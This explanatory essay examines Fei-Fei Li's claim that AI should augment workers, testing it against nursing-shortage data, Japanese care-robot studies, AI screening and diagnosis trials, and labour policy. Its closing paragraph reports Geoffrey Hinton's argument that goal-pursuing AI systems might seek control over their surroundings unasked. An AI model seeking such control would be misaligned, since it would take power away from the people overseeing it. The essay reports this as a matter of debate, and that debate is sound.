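# Fei-Fei Li on AI and Work: Augmenting People Instead of Replacing Them

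## What does Fei-Fei Li say AI should do for workers?

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, has argued since 2018 that people should build artificial intelligence to "augment" workers, helping them do their jobs rather than taking those jobs over. Her argument is part of a much older dispute over whether new machines take away people's work or make it worth more.

Li is best known for ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories. She and her students conceived it in 2006, and it supplied the data for the neural network whose success in 2012 set off the present boom in AI. She directed Stanford's AI Lab from 2013 to 2018 and was also chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud in 2017 and 2018, according to the Hoover Institution's *Fei-Fei Li on Curiosity, Audacity, and the Quest for Artificial Intelligence*. In 2019 she and colleagues launched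 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, a company whose models generate and simulate three-dimensional spaces. On 28 September 2026 World Labs (2026) announced an agreement to join the chipmaker AMD in a deal worth about $8.2 billion. AMD announced the deal's completion on 16 November, though its filing with the US securities regulator gives 13 November, according to the Korean reporter 권's *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략* (2026). Li is now AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, and reports directly to its chief executive, Lisa Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

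Li's argument depends on distinguishing tasks from jobs, and augmentation from automation. A task is one piece of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. An accounts clerk, for example, might type invoices into a ledger, match them to orders, phone suppliers about late deliveries and settle disputes over bills. If software reads each invoice and proposes an entry for the clerk to check and approve, that is augmentation, because the clerk still does the job but does it better or faster. If the software posts the entry without any clerk looking at it, that is automation, because AI now does a task that a person used to do. The clerk still has a job, but with one fewer task.

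### The claim from 2018 to 2026

In March 2018, while she was at Google Cloud, Li set out her position in a New York Times essay, "How to Make A.I. That's Good for People". She called her program human-centered AI and gave it three goals. AI should draw on a fuller picture of human intelligence, it should enhance people rather than replace them, and its makers should attend to its effects on people throughout. HAI was founded on the same three principles.

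In New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics*, an interview that followed HAI's launch in the spring of 2019, Li asked her interviewer, Anne-Marie Slaughter, which verb the public connects with AI. Slaughter suggested "learning", then "computing", and then "displacing" after Li explained that she meant the consequences. Li said HAI wanted to change the verb to "augment and enhance". She said she did not want to be naive and that jobs would shift, as they had with earlier technologies, but she asked people to put "far more resources and thoughts" into technology that works alongside humans. That request is about where effort should go, and it is compatible with quite a lot of job loss.

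In that interview, Li hoped that machines would one day reach disaster sites faster than rescuers can, without putting them at risk. Under the definitions above, this would be automation, though presumably welcome. She also described a Stanford colleague who uses satellite images to assess crops in poor regions, where it is very hard to send people to collect data. The AI does work that hardly anyone was doing, so it neither augments nor automates an existing job.

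Translation is harder to classify as augmentation or automation. Li imagined seamless medical translation that would let doctors and patients everywhere exchange information, and Slaughter pointed out that many city doctors cannot talk to some of their patients without a translator. A translation app augments such a doctor's work but automates the hospital interpreter's, so the classification depends on whose job one considers. Li usually considers the job of the person using the tool.

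Li made nearly the same argument two years later in Scale AI's *Human-Centered AI with Fei-Fei Li* (2021), a conversation with the data company's founder, Alexandr Wang. She said that people hear "AI" and think of truck drivers losing their jobs to machines, and she called "augment" a much more important verb. Her leading example was again health care. She also said that AI could multiply teachers' abilities, and that it could protect factory workers from harm while raising productivity and respecting their dignity.

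Li talks more about dignity in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an undated interview. She recalled interviewing a warehouse worker who was injured by the intense workload that machine surveillance imposed on him. She said that taking away human dignity is one of the most profound wrongs machines do to individuals. A similar idea, called the "Dignity Economy", appears in the summary of her podcast conversation with Vijay Pande of the venture capital firm a16z.

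In the warehouse case, the man kept his job and the machine made him do it faster. That comes close to meeting the definition of augmentation, but Li condemns workplaces like this. Her rule that AI should augment workers must therefore include a condition she does not spell out, something like a requirement that the machine not leave workers worse off, either physically or in their standing.

In October 2026, two weeks after the AMD announcement, 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026) presented a Chinese version of another interview with Li, by Dawn Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute. Its introduction paraphrases Li as saying she is very uncomfortable when people attach the word "replace" to AI. She would like the public to drop the word and think of AI as augmenting or enhancing people, which is at least what she hopes it will do. She sees AI as a means to a good society in which everyone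 can grow and flourish. Li gave the interview before the purchase, although the headline presents these as her first remarks as an AMD executive. The interview is probably "Letting Robots Know Where They Stand", one of the earliest episodes listed for the Berggruen Institute's podcast *Futurology*, so her remarks may be much older than the headline.

The same introduction begins by claiming that Li says outright that AI cannot replace humans, but the remarks it then paraphrases express a hope. The two are easy to confuse, and people reporting her views often do so.

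Li raised a worry about who gains in a later interview with the historian Stephen Kotkin for the Hoover Institution. In the Chinese text, 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she says that fast productivity growth does not by itself spread wealth and opportunity, and that it pains her most to see school and university teachers left behind by the change. In 2021 she had named teachers among the people AI would help.

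### Why a changed task need not end a job

The reasoning behind "augment" is that a job is a bundle of tasks. AI takes over or speeds up some of them and the person keeps others, so the job changes but survives. In the New America interview, Li described a division of labour in which machines and humans each do what they are best at, which for machines includes remembering and combining large amounts of data. She often uses health care as an example, because clinicians have too much work and too much information to take in, and she hopes machines can give them back time for "the human caring".

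The premises are hard to dispute, since very few jobs consist of one task, but the conclusion needs more support. Suppose an accounts office has five clerks who each work 40 hours a week and spend 16 of them typing invoices (the figures are invented). If software takes over the typing, each clerk still has 24 hours of other work, so the job of clerk survives, in line with the argument. But the office now has only 5 × 24 = 120 hours of work left, which is enough for three clerks. The manager can keep all five and get more done, or cut two jobs.

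More generally, let *N* be the number of clerks, *s* the share of their hours that AI takes over, and *g* the factor by which the amount of work the office wants done grows. The office then needs

*N* × (1 − *s*) × *g*

clerks, and the number holds steady only if *g* is at least 1/(1 − *s*). If AI takes over a tenth of the hours, the office must want about 11% more work done. At four tenths it must want 67% more, and at eight tenths five times as much. New tasks, such as checking what the software has posted, add some hours back. Still, an argument that is comfortable when AI does a little of each job becomes demanding when AI does most of it.

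Besides demand, the argument assumes that the remaining tasks are worth a salary, that they need to be done by the same person, and that the clerk is good at them. The clerk's phone calls to suppliers could go to a call centre and the disputes to a lawyer, which would break up the job even though no machine can do either task. Someone hired for fast and accurate typing may also be a poor negotiator.

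It is unclear how long people will keep the tasks that AI cannot yet do. In the New America interview, Li described AI as "still very narrow" and very limited in its ability, and in 2021 she still called it nascent, so it was natural to assume that people would keep most of the tasks in any job. But in the same 2021 conversation she said that large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, had brought progress that nobody could have imagined a couple of years earlier. AI has advanced much further since, and an argument based on what machines cannot do has to be checked again whenever they become able to do more.

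Li's own research program aims to shorten it. HAI's principle of human-inspired AI calls for machines that are more empathetic, more aware of context and able to learn without masses of labelled data. Li wants these abilities so that machines can work with people, and says today's technology is not good enough for that. But a program that can tell how angry a supplier is could coach the clerk through the phone call or make the call itself. In July 2026 Li took part in a discussion, listed by World Labs, of how simulation can make the next generation of robotics possible. A robot that has learned to lift and carry in a simulated warehouse can likewise work beside a porter or replace one. In both cases the buyer, not the research, determines whether the machine helps the worker or takes over the work.

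### A forecast, an aim and a choice of words

Li tends to make three claims together: that AI will not replace most jobs, that engineers should build it to augment people, and that everyone should stop saying "replace". These claims are logically separate. For example, someone who expects mass unemployment has especially strong reason to want tools that keep people in work.

Of Li's claims, the forecast is the one that labour data could contradict, and also the one she hedges most, given what she told Slaughter about shifting jobs. The relevant evidence is employment, hours, pay and hiring in occupations with high exposure, meaning that AI can do or speed up a large share of their tasks, compared with similar occupations with low exposure. Exposure alone doesn't show what will happen to workers, since a highly exposed clerk may end up twice as productive or out of work. Data from firms that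 adopt AI would be more useful, because they show whether output grows enough to keep the staff busy. The word "most" also allows for large job losses. If AI eliminated one job in five in a country with 160 million workers, 32 million people would lose their jobs and the forecast would still be true. The forecast also has no date, so it is hard to refute in any particular year.

Employment figures cannot refute Li's aim, because if half of all clerks lost their jobs to software, she could fairly answer that she had been trying to prevent this. Whether the aim is sound depends partly on values, and her example of rescuers is a useful check on those, because nobody thinks a person should enter a collapsing building just to keep the task human. It also depends on whether designers can influence the outcome at all. A developer can sell software that proposes entries for a clerk to approve, and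 a year later the employer can switch off the approval step. Tracking what buyers do with a set of tools sold as assistants over two or three years would give better evidence on this than any count of jobs, as would figures on how much research money goes to such tools. Li's concern for dignity needs different evidence, on injuries, pace of work and how much say workers have, because every labour survey would have counted the warehouse worker as employed.

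Li's advice about language assumes, without proof, that the verb people use affects what they build, fund and fear. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving two groups of engineers or managers the same brief for a new tool, with "replace" in one version and "augment" in the other, and comparing the resulting designs or staffing plans. Li presents the new verb as a commitment of HAI's and not as a finding, which is reasonable for a founding principle. But the advice is a problem where "replace" is the accurate word. A truck that drives itself with an empty cab has replaced its driver. HAI's principles also commit it to understanding and predicting how AI affects people, and its economists would struggle to do that for truck drivers if they had to describe the loss of the driver's job as an enhancement.

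## Why does she use nursing and caregiving as her example, and does it hold?

Li has looked after sick parents for much of her life and has researched AI for hospitals for more than a decade, so nursing is probably the job she knows best apart from her own. It also suits her argument, because many hospitals and care homes have more work than staff, much of the work is physical, and few people want a machine to take over all of it. Studies of care robots mostly support her. Her claim is weaker in diagnosis, where AI working alone has recently beaten doctors.

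### A nurse's day

In her memoir *The Worlds I See* (2023), which Science Friday excerpted as *Keeping Humans At The Center Of Artificial Intelligence*, Li describes shadowing Terry Platchek, a paediatrician at a Stanford children's hospital, in about 2015. Her research partner, the physician Arnold Milstein, had sent her to see how staff keep their hands clean during a shift. She paid more attention to how they treated frightened families, and decided that no technology could replace that. She also met a nurse who was devastated because a patient had just fallen, the first in the nurse's decades on the job. Li thought AI would be worth the effort if it could prevent such accidents. From then on, everyone who joined her team had to shadow clinicians before writing any code.

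Platchek told Li he was tired of technology executives talking about putting people like him out of work, and that she and Milstein seemed to be the only ones who wanted to help him. Li answered that delivering care was "maybe the most human thing we're capable of". She added that she would not want AI to replace it even if it could, a value judgment that does not depend on what machines can do.

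Li's practical argument begins with how many tasks a nurse does. In an early interview with Caltech, she said that an intensive-care nurse does more than 100 different tasks, and that some of them, such as endless typing into patients' charts, take time away from patients. In Stanford Engineering's podcast *The future of the innovation economy*, she spoke of "hundreds of daily tasks" for a nurse in a nursing home and said that AI would help with some of them without replacing the whole job. She also argues that nurses are exhausted and that there are too few of them. A machine that fetches medicine, lifts a patient or watches a bed would therefore give nurses time back, and their employers would have no reason to dismiss anyone.

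The nursing shortage protects jobs in Li's argument. Without it, employers could hire fewer nurses even if machines took over only some of their tasks. Her reasoning works as long as machines save less labour than a ward is missing. Suppose the ward needs 100 hours of nursing a day and has staff for 90 (the figures are invented). If a robot does 5 hours of fetching and carrying, it eases the strain and threatens nobody's job. If it does 20, only 80 hours are left for people, and the manager can cut 10 hours of staffing.

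She gave a more personal version in August 2026, in Huberman Lab's *Using AI to Increase Your Intelligence & Enrich Humanity*. She is an only child caring for two very old and very sick parents who do not speak English, and she would love a robot to take on some of the physical labour. She said it would not take away the family's responsibility or love. She had just spent a month in hospital with her father, watching nurses who walk miles in a shift to fetch things. But when Andrew Huberman asked what robots might be doing in 12 months, she preferred to look 30 years ahead.

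A surgeon used a da Vinci robot to operate on Li's father's liver. Li said he lost about a tenth of the blood that patients lose in a typical operation, and she credited the robot's keyhole technique. She called the operation a deep collaboration between human and machine. The operation is weak evidence about AI, though, because the surgeon controlled the robot throughout.

Li asked the surgeon afterwards whether an AI trained on every such operation ever performed could do the job by itself. The surgeon had no clear answer. Livers are full of blood vessels and differ greatly between patients, and Li thought that even the whole world's operations might supply too little data. She concluded that a surgeon working with a robot is far better than an "under-learned robot" working alone. But she then wondered whether researchers could build a simulated liver and train a robot on endless variations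 of it. If they can, her reason for keeping the surgeon no longer holds. World Labs already makes simulated environments, partly for training robots.

### How short of carers are we?

Li is right that the world has too few nurses, but the gap is narrowing. The World Health Organization's *Nursing workforce grows, but inequities threaten global health goals* (2025) put the shortage at 5.8 million in 2023, down from 6.2 million in 2020, and projected 4.1 million for 2030. The US government's *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (HRSA, 2025) forecasts that the country will have 8% fewer registered nurses than it needs in 2028 and 3% fewer in 2038.

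A 3% gap gives Li's argument little support. Tools that saved each registered nurse about a quarter of an hour in an eight-hour shift would close it, and employers could use any further time saved to cut staff as easily as to improve care. The shortage is much larger among licensed practical nurses, who have less training and do more of the basic bedside work. HRSA expects their supply in 2038 to meet only 70% of demand, so each of them would have to do about 43% more work to fill the gap. Shortages also vary widely by state. The same forecast has California 22% short of registered nurses in 2038 and Wyoming with a 79% surplus.

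These forecasts assume that nurses will keep training and quitting at past rates, which is far from certain. Becker's Hospital Review's *National RN shortage to shrink, LPN demand to swell* reports that in a 2024 survey of more than 800,000 US nurses, 18% said they planned to leave within five years for reasons other than retirement, particularly stress and burnout. Machines that made the work less exhausting might keep some of them, which supports Li's argument.

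Low pay is a large part of the problem among the aides who wash, dress and feed people. PHI, a group that campaigns for better care jobs, estimates in *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025) that direct care will have 9.7 million job openings from 2024 to 2034. About 772,000 of those are new jobs, and the rest, more than nine in ten, will arise because workers change occupations or stop working. Direct care workers earned a median of $17.36 an hour in 2024, and in every state their median wage was below that of other occupations with similar or lower entry requirements. PHI calls low compensation a key reason why home care agencies struggle to recruit and keep staff.

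Raising that pay is largely up to governments, since Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, covers 68% of US spending on home and community care. *Rising Home Care and Falling Wages* (2026), a study of the move towards care at home, warns that shortages may worsen unless home care workers' pay improves. The economist Susan Athey, who appeared with Li on the Stanford Engineering podcast, argued that societies under-invest in nursing and elder care, that AI could help people move into such jobs, and that governments could pay for the services. WHO reports that some poorer countries train nurses faster than they create posts for them. A robot that saves nursing time is of little use to hospitals there that cannot afford to hire the nurses already looking for work.

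Demand for care will keep growing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects 847,300 new jobs for home health and personal care aides between 2025 and 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). Such figures don't prove a shortage, though people often cite them as if they did. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that the projection method ties labour supply to demand and so cannot show an overall shortage. The projections also assume that technology will advance at its historical pace.

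A shortage of carers helps them ask for higher pay. If robots relieve the shortage, carers may have less back strain but also less bargaining power. Li does not discuss this trade-off when she uses the example. Because of it, pay matters as much as headcount in judging whether care robots help workers.

### From a camera to an alert

Li's own research focuses more on monitoring than on physical tasks such as lifting. She calls the approach ambient intelligence, meaning sensors and AI built into a room that detect what people are doing and what they need. Her team began with hand hygiene. A sensor near a soap dispenser records people entering a patient's room. It can be a depth sensor, which captures body shapes by measuring the distance to each surface, without recording ordinary pictures of faces. Software tracks people from frame to frame and classifies their movements, such as using the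 dispenser or walking past it. If someone reaches the bed without cleaning their hands, the system can send a reminder.

The software learns to classify movements from clips that people have labelled, and in 2015 no suitable collection existed. One student who turned Li down had asked about this, and about how slowly medical journals publish. Setting the threshold for an alert is also difficult. Nurses will soon ignore a system that reacts to every doubtful movement, but if it alerts them only when a lapse is certain, it will miss others.

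In a 2020 Nature review, *Illuminating the dark spaces of healthcare with ambient intelligence*, Albert Haque, Milstein and Li extended the idea to intensive care, operating theatres and older people's homes. That December, in a conversation published as Stanford HAI's *As AI Shifts Jobs, How Do We Prepare the Workforce?*, Li imagined sensors that would remind a person to take pills, pick up changes in sleep, and flag frequent trips to the toilet that might mean a urinary infection. A home care worker would act on the information. This is fairly pure augmentation, since no aide can watch someone day and night.

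In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Chengshu Li, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues (2022) studied what people want from household robots. They asked 1,461 people how much they would like a robot to do each of roughly 2,000 everyday activities, then built 1,000 of the activities into a simulated environment for training and testing robots. Fei-Fei Li told Schmidt Sciences that most people want help with chores such as cleaning toilets and washing floors.

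The survey is a good way to find out what customers want, but it is less helpful on jobs, because a task a householder would gladly hand to a robot may be one that a cleaner or an aide does for a living. Li also told Schmidt Sciences that some old people would rather have a trusted machine than another person help them in the bathroom, because it would give them back their privacy. That is a humane reason to build such a machine, but helping people use the toilet is among the core duties PHI lists for home care workers, so a robot that does it alone is automating part of their job. Here Li puts the dignity of the person receiving care ahead of having a human do the task, and most people would probably agree with her.

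### Care robots in Japan

The best evidence on how robots affect care jobs comes from Japan, which has an ageing population, a shrinking workforce and a government that subsidises robots for nursing homes. In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) studied about 860 nursing homes that answered a 2017 national survey. The robots included devices for moving residents out of bed, walking aids, and systems that monitor or talk to residents.

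Simply comparing homes with and without robots would mislead, because a well-run home may be better at both buying equipment and keeping staff. The researchers therefore used the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. Homes in prefectures that planned to subsidise more robots had more reason to buy them, however well the homes were run. If staffing differs where subsidies led to more robots, the robots are a plausible cause, provided the subsidies affected staffing in no other way. The researchers found that homes with robots had less difficulty keeping staff and employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts.

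In an earlier version, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) also reported that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses, which they considered consistent with a lighter burden of care. Nurses may be content to earn less if they work fewer night shifts, but earning less for the same hours is a pay cut. The abstract of the 2026 version includes the staffing results but not the wage finding.

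A later study, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), surveyed the same homes in 2020 and 2022. It found that employment and retention rose in homes that adopted robots, especially among non-regular care workers and where the robots did monitoring. Carers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, much as Li hopes, and the homes used fewer restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers. Productivity rose by 2%, according to ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024). These are correlations, so the homes that bought robots may have been improving anyway. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Lee and colleagues add that robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls, which Li had hoped AI would prevent.

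Both studies support Li on jobs, but Japanese law helped protect those jobs. Nursing homes there must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, so a manager cannot use robots to cut staff below that level. The homes in the 2017 study are also non-profit and charge regulated prices, and the main type is about 97% full. A for-profit chain in a country without a staffing minimum might buy the same monitoring system and employ fewer people at night. The summary from Stanford's APARC, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, makes a stronger claim than the paper, in which Eggleston and colleagues conclude only that robots "do not necessarily harm workers or care quality".

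### When the machine reads the scan

Li usually assumes that a person working with a machine will do better than either alone. A large Swedish trial of breast screening supports part of that assumption. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to either the usual reading by two radiologists or reading with AI. The AI scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

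In January 2026, ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. So the AI augmented the radiologist who read the scan and, for most women, automated the work of the second reader. A country short of radiologists could use the time saved without dismissing anyone, as in Li's nursing example. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so its results don't measure how much the remaining radiologist contributes.

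Microsoft AI did test a machine by itself. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presents its study, published that month in *Science*, comparing its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Each had to ask questions, order tests and reach a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% for the AI and 47% for physicians.

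With a gap that wide, adding a doctor to the AI could make the results worse. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 of the hard cases after the AI has diagnosed 83 correctly. If the doctor overrules one in ten of the correct diagnoses, about 8 patients lose a correct diagnosis, and the doctor must correct about half of the AI's 17 errors to break even. The pair does better than the AI alone only if the doctor is good at telling when the AI is wrong, which is a different skill from diagnosing patients unaided.

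These were simulated cases, with nobody to examine, comfort or persuade to take a test, so they leave out most of what Li admired on the children's ward. Still, they count against her assumption about pairs. Her surgery example doesn't support it either, because she kept the human in charge there for lack of data, and medical text is far more plentiful than recordings of liver operations. She seems to accept something close to this. When Huberman told her that AI had traced his dizziness to low blood pressure after a specialist got it wrong, she said that doctors could use the tool, and that it could also help people who have no immediate access to a doctor, for whom the AI would be working alone.

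### What nurses and carers want

In the December 2020 conversation, Mary Kay Henry, then president of the Service Employees International Union, told Li that the main issue for care workers was how employers involve them when introducing technology. She said the workers had plenty of ideas about using it to complement their work, and wanted help moving to something else if it was going to replace them. But many had irregular hours and no union, so they had no way to discuss this with their employers.

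Henry also gave an example that fits Li's argument better than most of her own. In a government-funded pilot, home care workers used phones and tablets to tell doctors about changes in an old person's weight, blood pressure or skin colour. According to Henry, hospital admissions fell 30% in a six-month study, and the workers came to see their skill differently. The technology disappeared when the funding ran out.

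Li agreed that technology companies involve workers too little and offered her hand-hygiene project as a better model. Researchers had warned her team that nurses' privacy would rule out the project. The team explained the system to the nurses and listened to their concerns, and she said the nurses became its "biggest allies and partners". This is to her credit, but it does not fully answer Henry. The Stanford nurses had influence because the researchers wanted their cooperation. A nurse whose employer buys a finished system may have none unless a contract or a law provides it.

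The hand-hygiene system might also worry staff, because its purpose is to check whether they follow the rules. The record that triggers a friendly reminder could equally go to a manager looking for someone to discipline. Depth images hide faces, but anyone with the shift rota can work out who was in a room at a given time. Li knows about the problem, having co-written *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* (Martinez-Martin and colleagues, 2021), a Lancet Digital Health paper that deals with privacy, consent and the monitoring of staff. Hospitals could reduce the risk by reporting results only for whole wards and agreeing never to use the data in disciplinary cases. Without such limits, ward sensors could lead to the kind of machine surveillance that Li condemned when it injured a warehouse worker.

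Nurses' unions object more strongly to software that directs their work. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Half said their employer used algorithms to score how much care each patient needed, and about two-thirds of those said the scores did not match their own assessments. Union surveys tend to attract people with complaints, so the true proportions may be lower. Hospitals can use these scores to help set staffing levels, so a low score can mean fewer nurses on a shift.

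Li could fairly reply that she wants machines to fetch, lift and watch, and that she has never asked for software to overrule a nurse. But the hospital still decides how to use the time they save. California law limits how many patients a hospital can assign to each nurse, so an hour saved on charting there is likely to go to patients or rest. Most American states have no such general limit, and a hospital can use that hour to give every nurse another patient.

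## How serious does she think job disruption is, and what would she do about it?

Li thinks AI is already disrupting work and that politicians and scholars pay too little attention to the disruption. She ranks it among AI's most pressing problems, well ahead of human extinction, which she treats as science fiction. She mostly proposes research and education, which would do little for someone who loses a job next year.

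### The "messy middle"

In late 2023, when fears of catastrophe dominated the public debate about AI, The Economist listed Li's priorities as disinformation, bias and job disruption in its summary of *Fei-Fei Li on how to really think about the future of AI* (2023), an episode of its podcast Babbage. Li said something close to this herself in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values* (2024), where she named disinformation and "painful labor market change" as risks to society and democracy.

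At a November 2025 forum on AI and the economy held by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, she complained that people hear only about "total extinction" or "total utopia" when they "need to hear the facts". A month later, in Tim Ferriss's podcast episode *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI*, she said it was hyperbolic to claim that "everybody's job will be gone", and just as hyperbolic to promise a world without scarcity. She sees a "messy middle" between these extremes, in which changes are already reaching office workers, manual workers, and hotel and restaurant staff.

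Li's messy middle is very wide. In December 2026 the AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee said that 40% was "a very conservative estimate" of the jobs AI will take, as Ganglani reports in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (2026). He said language models and agents had advanced faster than he predicted. Losing 40% of jobs would be a social upheaval, but it is still far from everybody's job, so it falls in Li's middle, as does losing 2%. She is probably right that the outcome will fall somewhere in this middle, but a government deciding how much to set aside for unemployment benefits needs a narrower range.

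### What she concedes in 2026

Li has become more open about how little anyone knows. In a 2026 interview for the consulting firm BCG, the host asked her about companies that had laid people off because of AI and then rehired some of them. She said the effect on the labour market was "still unsettled", and that it was too early to tell whether the change was too fast or too slow in some places. Her answer is sensible, but it makes her forecast that AI will not replace most jobs look more like a hope.

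She also told BCG that expert software engineers gain a great deal from AI coding tools, while junior engineers gain less and "are still catching up". This is awkward for her argument, because a tool can augment a senior engineer by automating a junior's work. For example, a senior engineer who used to hand routine repairs to two juniors might now do them with an AI tool in an afternoon, which makes the senior more productive but leaves the juniors with less to do. Juniors also become experts partly by doing these repairs, so they can catch up only if someone still hires them.

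Li also acknowledges damage in the film industry. She told Andrew Huberman on his podcast, Huberman Lab, that people had used AI tools to assemble short films and some of almost feature length. She described Hollywood's fear that AI is affecting the jobs of actors and screenwriters, and said she thinks it is. She would like to discuss the technology somewhat separately from the jobs, though she admitted that the two are "entangled". She called times of change moments of "both opportunity and loss".

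Li's most important concession is that higher productivity, which she believes in, "doesn't automatically translate into shared prosperity". She said this in 2024 and repeated the point in her Hoover Institution interview with Stephen Kotkin. Augmentation can therefore succeed technically and still leave workers no better off. If a clerk uses AI to process twice as many invoices for the same salary, the financial gain goes to the employer or its customers.

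In June 2026 the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 attributed a much bleaker forecast to Li, that only two kinds of worker will remain, top specialists and highly self-driven generalists who can manage several things at once. The idea came from David Rogier of MasterClass, a company that sells online courses, and Li agreed with it when it came up in an interview. That is a smaller commitment than making the prediction herself, but it still fits badly with her nursing example. She expects nurses and home carers to keep their jobs, though most of them are neither top specialists nor generalists of that sort.

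### Science, schools and existing regulators

On the Stanford Engineering podcast, Li set out a policy framework that she said HAI had been promoting. She wants "science, no science fiction", with governments basing rules on data and measurement rather than far-fetched talk of extinction. She wants them to be pragmatic and work through existing agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States. She also wants public investment in universities and the rest of the public sector.

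Li thinks the evidence on jobs is unsettled, so better measurement would help. The FDA would help much less, because it can check whether a device that watches hospital beds is safe and accurate but has no say in how many nurses the hospital employs afterwards. A workplace safety inspector would have been more use to the injured warehouse worker Li interviewed. Her principle of relying on existing regulators could easily cover labour inspectors too, but her usual example is medicine.

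She argues for public research because of who controls the resources. In a June 2026 interview for Scientific American, she told Rachel Nuwer that US federal investment in science had not grown for many years, while computing power, data and talent were rapidly gathering in private companies (*Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). She said this concentration was unsustainable in the long run.

Susan Athey, the economist on the Stanford Engineering panel, argued that companies often develop AI to cut costs, so they may neglect tools that help people do more. Much of the cost of something like an AI nursing assistant is in inventing it, and adapting it for another hospital is cheaper. If universities did some of the inventing, entrepreneurs could handle the rest. This is a good reason to fund research into augmentation, but a weaker reason to fund AI research in general, since buyers can use the same advance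 to help hospital porters or to replace them.

Li is most ambitious about education. She told the panel that if AI can pass standardised tests, schools should stop spending more than twelve years bringing children up to the level of AI and testing them on what they have memorised. She told Ferriss about an English teacher she had heard about who, on the first day of term, showed the class the best essay AI could produce, explained its faults and gave it a B minus. Students could use AI, but anyone who handed in its work unimproved would also get a B minus. To earn an A, they could think for themselves and build on what it wrote. Li prefers this to policing the use of AI. The scheme is attractive, but once AI can write an A essay, the teacher will need another way to show students what their own effort adds.

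She also wants schools to teach children how to prompt AI, and called Socrates humanity's best prompter because he sought truth by asking questions. She thinks adults should learn what AI is and how they can use it, though many needn't learn to code. "By learning, one feels more in control," she told Huberman Lab. She is especially concerned about teachers, and when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, she emailed the principal of her child's elementary school to offer a guest lecture.

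For people whose jobs are at risk, feeling in control may not be enough. A translator can become expert at correcting machine translations and still earn half as much per page as before. School reform is also slow, since a child who starts school in 2027 will probably not look for a full-time job until about 2040.

For adults who lose their jobs before then, Li talks about reskilling, but she says little about who should pay for it or what people should live on while they retrain. BCG's host told her that about 75% of chief executives were pushing to train their existing staff. Employers have much less reason to train people they are about to dismiss than people they intend to keep. Neale Mahoney, another economist on the Stanford panel, wanted the country to strengthen its safety net before anyone knows who will lose their jobs. Li has no comparable proposal on income support. According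 to the summary in 虎嗅网, she told Kotkin that public resources should support universities and the public sector, and that society should look after people who fall behind.

### A hiring rule at World Labs

Li told Ferriss in 2025 that she would not hire any software engineer at her company, World Labs, "who does not embrace AI collaborative software tools". She said the tools were imperfect, but that willingness to use them showed an open mind and an ability to grow. She added that degrees now mattered less to her than what applicants had learned and how quickly they could put new tools to use.

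An employer can reasonably ask for this, much as a hospital can require nurses to use electronic records. World Labs had about 50 people, according to one of its executives, and Li says its young technologists could have joined any company they wanted, so the rule is a small burden on them. The same rule would be harsher at the only large employer in a town, because a worker who disliked the tools could not easily go elsewhere.

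It is also weak evidence about whether AI empowers workers. If a company hires only engineers who like the tools, its staff will report that the tools are good. Li has also said that AI should not take away people's agency, their power to decide things for themselves. An applicant who must accept AI to get a job has less of that power, even if the tools then make the work more satisfying.

Li has a commercial interest in the optimistic answer. Before its sale to AMD, World Labs sold its world-building software, Marble, to film-makers and game developers. In August 2026 she told Bloomberg that Marble could greatly reduce the resources and time game developers needed, according to a Chinese version in 网易智能's *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (2026). Some of the time saved would be that of artists who build game environments. She gave Ferriss the example of a school theatre using Marble to create a medieval French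 town as a backdrop. Few schools could have paid for such a set anyway, so nobody loses work, but a game studio with salaried artists could use Marble to do some of their work.

Her commercial interest is a reason to check her claims against evidence from people who don't sell AI, but it doesn't show she is insincere. She was making the same argument from a university in 2019, and not everyone with an AI company plays down job losses. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded one, predicts enormous losses.

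### Does talk of extinction distract from jobs?

Many AI researchers reject Li's ranking of the risks. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is the best known of them. He and two of his students built the network that won Li's ImageNet contest in 2012, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more control over one's surroundings. A system that pursues goals well might therefore seek control without being asked, and people have little experience controlling anything more intelligent than themselves.

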